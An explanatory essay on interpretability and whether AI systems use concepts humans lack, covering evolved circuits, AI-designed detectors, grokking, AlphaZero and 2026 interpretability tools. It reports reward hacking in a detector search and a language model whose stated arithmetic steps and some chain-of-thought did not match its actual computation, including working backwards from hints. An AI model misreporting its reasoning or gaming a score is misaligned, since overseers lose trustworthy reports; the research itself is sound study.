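Let S be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "No proof of this sentence in S has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." Gödel found a way to write such sentences as statements about numbers. If G had a proof that short, G would be false, and checking the proof step by step would yield a proof in S that G is false. S would then contain proofs of both G and its opposite, which is impossible in a consistent system. So G has no proof that short, which makes it true.

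G can be proved in S by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none of them proves G. But every proof of G in S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The argument for G in the paragraph above takes only a few lines because it assumes that S is consistent, which Gödel showed cannot be proved within S. Adding that assumption to S gives a stronger system in which G has a short proof.

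Some of this favours Deutsch, since a better idea may shorten an argument that looks hopelessly long. A mathematician who accepted only S could never finish reading a proof of G, even if each step were elementary, but one who accepted a single further assumption could quickly learn why G is true.

But no single system removes the problem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide whether any given statement is a theorem of a system that includes arithmetic. If a computer could calculate, from a theorem's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could decide this by searching all the proofs up to that limit. No such limit can therefore be calculated, and every such system has short theorems whose shortest proofs are unmanageably long. People may never think of the assumption that would shorten a given proof, or may have no reason to trust it. Sentences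 like G are artificial, however, and nobody knows how many of the theorems that mathematicians care about have such long proofs.

### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues offer a formal argument about neural networks. At any point in its calculation, a network's internal state is a list of numbers. A distinction divides the possible states into those with some property and those without it, so every set of states corresponds to one distinction. They compare the number of distinctions with the number of descriptions.

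Every description in words, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols, so people could in principle list all descriptions, shortest first, and number them. But Georg Cantor proved that no such list can cover all the sets that can be formed from infinitely many states. If some of the states are numbered too, there is a set that contains each numbered state exactly when the description with the same number does not cover it. This set differs from the first described set over state 1, from the second over state 2, and so on, so no description on the list matches it. If a network could be in infinitely many states, some distinctions between them would therefore have no description.

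Real networks store numbers to a limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ possible distinctions, each of which separates one set of states from the rest. With N = 10, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinctions. People can describe every one of them with ten binary digits, one for each state, writing 1 if the state is in the set and 0 if it is not. Most of the descriptions cannot be much shorter than that. There are only 62 strings of one to five binary digits, so at most 62 of the 1,024 distinctions can have a label that short, whatever code people use.

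The descriptions quickly become unmanageable as units are added. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states, so a typical distinction between those states takes about 1,024 binary digits to describe. With twenty units, it takes about a million. A layer of a large language model has thousands of units, each with many possible values, so nobody could ever write out a typical distinction between its states.

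Pierucci and colleagues concede that this does not show that any trained model uses an indescribable distinction. Most of the possible distinctions are arbitrary divisions that correspond to nothing and play no part in the calculation. The same arithmetic applies to the mercury in a thermometer. If its height varies continuously, the possible heights also form infinitely many sets, but nobody takes this as evidence that thermometers have thoughts humans cannot understand.

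There is also reason to think that counting possible distinctions could never settle the matter. If a network uses a distinction, its weights compute it, so the weights and the program that runs them are a description of it. For a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, that description is 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Every distinction the model uses can therefore be described. People lack a description they can understand, and the number of possible distinctions does not show whether one exists.

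Pierucci and colleagues give a more helpful example of a possible alien concept. They imagine a pattern of activity in a model that appears for a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. A person would probably call this "violated expectation", but the model's category might be more exact and sort some cases differently, for a reason that no human phrase captures.

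### Categories that human language lacks

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe how people might come across such a category. In their example, life expectancy is falling in a community and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, social media and traffic records, and reports a single crucial factor, found in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be an undiscovered disease, which people would only need to name, or it may be a cause that does not fit "disease", "violence" or any other category they have.

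Davidson's followers might say that if the system had a category, we could always translate it. Cappelen and Dever reply that observers could see that a system was classifying things even if none of their own categories matched its classification. Davidson's method also starts from a speaker's beliefs, and an AI system may have none. The reply works against anyone who treats translation as the only evidence of a concept. Davidson himself could accept much of it, since he was discussing whole languages and allowed for gaps between them.

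People might learn the new category from examples. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference from colour samples. If people could learn the factor behind the falling life expectancy in the same way, it would have been comprehensible all along, and they would only have lacked a word for it.

Learning from examples has a limit, though. Suppose a learner has seen how the system classifies six of ten possible cases. The other four could go either way, so 2⁴ = 16 categories fit everything the learner has seen. People usually pick the right one because they share a sense of which categories are natural. An English speaker learning Russian, for example, does not seriously consider that a word might mean "light blue before noon". If the system's category seems unnatural to people, they will keep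 guessing wrong unless they memorise the answers, which they can do for ten cases but not for millions.

Cappelen and Dever accept that examples may not be enough and suggest that people could then use the closest human category. A case in their earlier book shows the danger in this. A program has learned to recognise stop signs in photographs by responding to a complicated property of the image, S, which may have no expression in any human language. The closest human category is "stop sign", which fits the training photographs well. But a few pieces of coloured tape that a driver would ignore can change the program's answer, because the image no longer has S even though the sign is still a stop sign.

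Calling the property S adds a word for it to English but does little by itself to help us understand it. Cappelen and Dever invent the term "gloobish" for whatever feature an AI system detects when its red light flashes. Someone who knows only this can use the word correctly but has learned nothing about the feature. They would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as "arthritis" means a particular condition even for patients who know little about it, because patients defer to doctors. They leave open whether people can similarly defer to a machine that may not know anything.

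Even a completely opaque category can serve an ordinary human purpose. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a bank that trains a program to approve or refuse loans and scores it only on the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application. "Loans that are good for the bank" doesn't answer the question, because it explains why the program uses its criterion but not what the criterion is. Everyone at the bank understands the aim they gave the program, but nobody may be able to tell a customer why she was refused.

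## How optimisation produces workings that nobody designed

The bank program that refuses loans for reasons nobody can state is imaginary, but engineers routinely use the process that would produce one. They decide how to score results and have a computer search for something that scores well. The computer scores a candidate, tries random variations on it, keeps those that score higher, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Training a neural network is a similar search, except that the software calculates which changes to make.

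A search that selects designs only by score will keep a tangled design over one that people can follow if the tangled one scores slightly higher. Tangled designs may also be much more common. If 1,000 designs would do a job well enough and engineers could follow only 10 of them, a search that stopped at one of the 1,000 at random would have a 1 per cent chance of stopping at a design they could follow. Real searches are more likely to stop at designs they can reach through a series of small improvements, but those designs need not be easy to understand.

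### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes how he used a search to configure a real chip. The chip consisted of small cells, and software could change what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Thompson used 100 cells, whose settings filled 1,800 bits. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but he allowed neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. Many people thought the task could not be done under those conditions, which required cells that react within 5 nanoseconds to tell apart tones whose cycles last at least 100,000 nanoseconds.

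The search began with 50 random settings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best setting went into the next generation unchanged, and the computer made the other 49 by recombining good settings and flipping two or three bits in each. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, apart from rare spikes that disappeared about 600 generations later. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

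To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze as many as he could at constant values without harming the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 had to stay active, including some with no path of connections to the output. Freezing one of these, whose own output led nowhere, degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked across the range of about 10°C to which the population had been exposed, but began to falter when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

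Thompson explains that no engineer would design a circuit like this because doing so on paper would require solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers instead divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect each other, and treat each cell as a switch that is either on or off. The search had no such restrictions, and the circuit it produced uses the cells as amplifiers, which is what they physically are. Human designs are therefore comprehensible partly because people could not produce them without understanding them.

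Later tests on the circuit explained much of what had puzzled Thompson. The unconnected cells lie beside the routes of some sensitive signals and slightly change how long those signals take to arrive. The tests did not explain how the circuit measures time. Whenever the input is high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and then does nothing. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly registers how long it had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. The best guess was that a stray charge built up slowly somewhere in the silicon. Even without a full explanation, the tests showed that the circuit is very unlikely to misbehave suddenly after months of good service, because it resets completely in every cycle.

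### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

Engineers now run searches like Thompson's on hardware they intend to use. Chips for very high radio frequencies normally require years of expertise, hand-made layouts and ready-made templates, according to a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* by Karahan, Liu and colleagues. Their group at Princeton, led by Kaushik Sengupta, instead specifies the performance it wants and has AI work backwards to a layout. Princeton University (2025) describes the results as often counterintuitive but better than traditional chips. Sengupta went further, telling The Engineer that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

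That claim is too strong if taken literally. The laws of electromagnetism that govern these chips are well known, and engineers can measure what any finished layout does. But they lack a short explanation of why one layout works better than another, which would help them draw the next one by hand.

Physicists have gone further in explaining some strange designs for gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these ripples in space-time, bounces laser light along two arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program to search for better layouts. It started from a grid of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable settings. Making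 a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it, so the program could change the layout by changing these settings.

After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search had found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, even when the physicists tuned Voyager's settings for each task. At best, the new designs were 4.2 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager across a broad range of frequencies, and 5.3 times as sensitive in the range where two neutron stars should emit waves after merging. In that second range, the new designs were on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far in every direction covers nearly 70 times the volume, so it might observe nearly 70 times as many mergers.

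Nobody has built these detectors, and the figures come from simulations that leave out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. When the physicists calculated this noise for designs they had simplified, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors, so they had to optimise the designs again with longer cavities. The program also had to measure sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies, because with fewer it produced designs sharply tuned to exactly the frequencies it checked, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

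Adhikari, who had helped to optimise LIGO, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people". They had no symmetry, and he would have told a student who proposed one that it was ridiculous. The team made them easier to read by removing every part that made little difference, but still needed months to understand one design, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. They eventually realised that the ring probably relied on a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

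The program worked from a simulation of light and mirrors, so it had not copied the idea from the Russians. Physicists could recognise the idea because both had arrived at the same fact about light. The design for merging neutron stars was harder to understand. To get a version simple enough to explain, Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity of the one the search had found. They described three designs in detail. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had had such ideas, which is a smaller gain than the simulations showed.

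An unfamiliar design can also be simpler than the human one. In the 1990s, the physicist Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. When another of Krenn's programs searched for a way to do this, its design was nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was sure it was wrong. It turned out to be a simpler arrangement that borrowed from a separate area of optics. According to Quanta Magazine, a team in China built the experiment in 2024 and it worked.

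### Addition with waves

A neural network should be easier to examine than a chip. Probing Thompson's circuit sometimes stopped it from working, whereas researchers can read every weight in a network, change any number and repeat a run exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call mechanistic interpretability a strange science because researchers know every part of the network but still have to experiment to find out how the whole works.

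One of the most complete explanations so far concerns a network that does clock arithmetic. On a clock, four hours after 10 is 2, because the count starts again at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these sums and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent, because it had acquired a general method that nobody had given it.

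The method treats each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score made of several waves, all of which peak when *c* is the right answer. The same method works for numbers that start again at 5, where two waves are enough:

score of *c* = cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/5) + cos(4π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/5)

For 2 + 4, the right answer is 1, because 6 is one more than 5. The scores are:

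| Candidate *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | First wave | Second wave | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **5** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 2 | 4 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

Each wave is at its peak only for the right candidate, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then a multiple of 5 and the wave has completed a whole number of cycles.

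A single slow wave would work badly with 113 numbers, because the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it would score 0.998. The network used five faster waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles as the numbers run from 0 to 113. If the five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

The network is never given *a* + *b*, which is what it has to find. It turns *a* and *b* separately into sines and cosines and then combines them in a way that matches a formula from school trigonometry:

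cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

If *x* is the angle for *a* and *y* is the angle for *b*, the result is the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*. A similar formula brings in the candidate *c*.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five waves seriously harmed its performance. Removing everything except those waves cut its remaining error by 70 per cent, so the parts the explanation left out were mostly noise. The five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

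The network switched from memorising to the wave method because the training software also shrank all the weights slightly at each step, a common technique called weight decay. The wave method works with smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, so it gradually replaced the list. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to generalise. As with the detectors, pressure towards efficiency helped to produce something people could decode, though nobody had specified the wave method.

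Other researchers have since studied the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms, so we cannot tell which method a network uses from the task alone. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the waves emerge from random starting weights.

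This is a strange way to add, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it. Uncovering it took a great deal of manual work, even though the network had only one layer and did nothing but add.

### A model that adds one way and describes another

Language models are far larger, and their training text is full of human explanations of arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable stand-in made of 30 million features, each responding to something fairly specific, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how these features influenced one another to produce the answer.

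The model used two routes at the same time. In the approximate route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other route used only the last digits, so a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer.

The last-digit feature also appeared outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the publication year, 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature does what they think. This is better evidence than the tracing alone because they changed the original model rather than the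 stand-in.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers found no sign that it had used this method.

The model's explanation differed from its method because it learned to explain sums and to do them in different ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do sums in its head without such a guide, because people's writing contains the answers but seldom records what happened in their brains. Training rewarded right answers and plausible explanations, but did not require the explanations to describe how the model reached its answers. The model need not have been lying, since nothing suggests that it had access to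 its own workings.

Both claims about technology therefore hold in this one short conversation. The model reproduced a human account of addition, but the procedure it actually used did not come from a textbook. That procedure is not very alien, since people doing the sum in their heads might also notice that the answer is a little over 90 and must end in 5. The mismatch between the explanation and the procedure matters more, because it means that a model's human-sounding explanation is poor evidence that it works in a human way.

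The same problem affects longer reasoning. Anthropic found that when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. Someone who read only the text would have had trouble telling which calculations the model had actually done.

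These methods explained only part of what the model did. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their published examples came from these successes, so the unexplained cases may be stranger. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and a model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

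Nobody knows whether the rest can be explained in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand whatever algorithms allow networks to generalise, and argue that their field depends on it. Their account of learning offers some support, because a network can handle new cases only by picking up regularities in its data, and a regularity takes less space to state than the data that follow it. But they concede that a short description may not help anyone, since a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. Prior knowledge also helped in the successful cases. The physicists who studied the three-kilometre ring recognised an idea from old Russian papers, and the researchers who found waves in a network already knew trigonometry. This advantage may not last, because a network could rely on a regularity that nobody has ever described.

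## Whether AI systems use concepts that people lack

People may not have described a regularity because they haven't noticed it yet, or because they could never learn to recognise it. Pierucci and colleagues describe the problem using sets. M is the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H is the subset that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The remaining distinctions, X = M − H, are the alien concepts.

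People can acquire new concepts. A program that correctly sorted blood samples into blood groups in 1850 would have used a concept that people lacked until Karl Landsteiner discovered the groups around 1900. The strongest claim of incomprehensibility requires an AI system to use a concept that nobody could ever learn.

The obvious test is to try teaching people the distinction that an AI system uses. Success would show that people can learn it, but failure would not prove that they can't, because they may have had a poor teacher, the wrong examples or too little time.

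### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in the activity of its neural network. Human players and AlphaZero seem to have developed the same concepts because they face the same board and rules, so the concepts an AI system shares with people do not always come from people.

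Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared two versions of the program and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two preferred different moves. The stronger version would score about 68 points in 100 games against the other. Playing these positions well probably depends on something the program learned late in training.

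In each position, they compared the network's activity along the continuation AlphaZero chose with its activity along inferior ones it had considered. They defined a concept as a list of weights **v**, as many of them zero as possible, that gives the chosen continuation at least as high a score at every step *t*:

**v** · **z**(chosen, *t*) ≥ **v** · **z**(rejected, *t*)

Here **z** is the list of activity levels in one layer of the network, and the dot means multiplying each level by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a layer had three units, with levels of 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen continuation and 4, 3 and 1 on a rejected one. Putting all the weight on the second unit gives 5 for the chosen continuation and 3 for the rejected one, so that unit may track whatever made the chosen one better. The researchers mainly used a layer with 16,384 units. For plans that work by avoiding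 something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the resulting lists represented familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another program could learn. For each concept, they took an earlier stage of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the others. Another copy, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

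The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the layer they mainly used, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the positions themselves were no more varied. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity produced by AlphaZero's games than from the activity produced by human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

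The novelty filter measures what grandmasters know only indirectly, through the activations that human games produce in AlphaZero's network. A player may understand an idea well but seldom get the chance to use it.

The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

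| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If teaching had no effect and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

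They also concede that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level already look for them. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero puzzles could have tested this, but the study had none. It did have a control for the program that served as a pupil, a counterpart trained on random positions.

In one puzzle, for example, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra bishop move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

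Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, and provoking a weakness is an old idea. It is harder to explain why AlphaZero's network groups this puzzle with others that look quite different. Schut and colleagues could describe only roughly what the puzzles had in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two, which suggests that people can begin to learn a category from examples before anyone can define it.

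*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That conclusion is too general, because the researchers selected concepts that another program could learn from a few examples, and the grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles. The results support the view that AlphaZero uses some ideas that people had not learned but could. They reveal little about the concepts that the researchers filtered out.

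### Whether capable models converge

AI systems would have few concepts that people lack if all capable systems, including people, came to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models, at least, are moving in this direction. They found that as image models and language models grow larger, the models become more alike in which items they represent as similar. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

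Researchers can use captioned photographs to test whether an image model and a language model represent things similarly. They give the photographs to the image model and the captions to the language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the image model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the ten match. With 1,024 photographs, about 1 per cent would match by chance if the models were unrelated. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including how far apart they are.

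*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these global measures exaggerate the similarity of large models. The more numbers a model uses to represent each item, the more of them match another model's numbers by accident. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer models have 900 chances of a coincidental match, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

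To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs. Any similarity that remained had to be accidental. They took the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded as a threshold and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

counting anything below the threshold as zero. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

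They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Before the correction, a standard global measure of similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match image models more closely in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only in the nearest-neighbour measure.

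Others question what the similarity means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share a structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly because the events behind our data are not a representation, so representations cannot converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical problem. Suppose a pattern of activity appears for horses and also for some cows on dark nights. The pattern might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Measuring how closely two models' patterns vary together cannot show which of these the pattern represents.

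Agreement between models is good evidence that a distinction is not a quirk of one network, but even perfect agreement would not make the models comprehensible. If two networks grouped the same ten X-rays together, a doctor would still want to know what the X-rays had in common. Pierucci and colleagues point out that separately trained systems could converge on a distinction that people cannot describe. A shared reality may even make this more likely, because it contains regularities that nobody has noticed but that any sufficiently capable network might find.

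### Image features that people overlook

Image recognition provides evidence that networks use regularities people miss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a well-known example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019). Researchers already knew that they could make a network mistake a dog for a cat by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and many regarded this as a malfunction.

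Ilyas and colleagues altered many photographs in this way and labelled each one with the network's mistaken answer. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with obvious dogs labelled as cats. The researchers then trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered ones, where it did far better than chance. The faint patterns that made the first network mistake dogs for cats must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats, where they help to identify the animal.

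Later work makes these features look less alien. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, so human vision is somewhat sensitive to the changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the features were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. This suggests some of the features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training rather than features that every good vision system would discover.

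People also lack names for much of what they perceive. Most languages, for example, have few words for smells. Pierucci and colleagues mention a network that arranges scented molecules on a kind of map according to how they smell. The map predicts how people describe the smells and how several distantly related animal species respond to them. The network has organised something people can sense but could not easily have described.

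### A procedure for finding alien concepts

Researchers who look inside language models mostly report familiar concepts, such as places, grammatical number, refusal and deception. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the search method partly explains this. To find out whether a model represents deception, researchers typically collect honest and deceptive texts and look for a pattern of activity that separates them. If a model uses 1,000 distinctions and researchers search for 300 human concepts this way, they can find at most 300 of the distinctions, all of them human, even if people lack concepts for the other 700. Methods that start without labels reduce this bias but do not remove it, because researchers usually judge the results by whether they can name them.

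Pierucci and colleagues propose postponing the naming:

1. **Locate it.** Find a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, without deciding in advance what it should mean.
2. **Intervene on it.** Strengthen or suppress the pattern and measure what changes. Compare the result with random changes of the same size, which may disrupt the model without revealing anything about the pattern.
3. **Replicate the result.** Fix the method in advance and repeat the test on new data, because anyone who tries enough patterns will find some striking effects by accident.
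4. **Try to name it.** If several methods produce vague or conflicting descriptions while the pattern and its effects remain stable, it is a candidate for an alien concept.

Strengthening a pattern may have an effect that doesn't make sense to anyone. In one example, it makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter *a*.

Pierucci and colleagues describe their proposal as an abstract framework, not a complete method of discovery. The first three steps are ordinary good practice, and interpretability researchers already carry them out for familiar concepts. The fourth is less reliable, because people may fail to name something through lack of effort or knowledge. The waves in the network that learned clock arithmetic might have passed all four steps if the researchers had never studied trigonometry. A candidate can therefore lose its status at any time,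 and no experiment of this kind could rule that out.

### How much of a model's activity people can put into words

Two tools published in 2026 measure, in different ways, how much of a model's internal activity can be expressed in language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy receives a list of activity levels from the original model and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the list. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they score as

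1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean)

A pair that always guessed the average activity would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. After initial training on summaries of the text, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The figure of 60 to 80 per cent measures how much of the model's activity can be reconstructed, not how much of it is human. The missing part may include familiar details that did not fit into a short description. The recovered part may include information that people cannot read, because the reward depends only on reconstruction. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited this by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising the copy that writes the descriptions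 for straying too far from normal text, though the quality of the writing still declined.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring points in the text.

The tool is still useful. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language for no apparent reason. The tool repeatedly produced descriptions in which the user was really a native speaker of that language. Following this clue, the researchers traced the alien-looking behaviour to an ordinary clerical mistake in the training data, where someone had translated some questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

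The second tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies activity that could lead a model to use a particular word. It calculates how a small change at one point inside the model would affect the chance of each word appearing, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts separates a general tendency to mention something from the effect of any one context. The result is a direction of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can combine to form.

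The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity but had a disproportionate effect. In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

The researchers then split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up only 6 or 7 per cent of a representation. Swapping it for another concept's inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part, with a change of the same size, did so in 5 per cent. Anthropic reports that without its J-space the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

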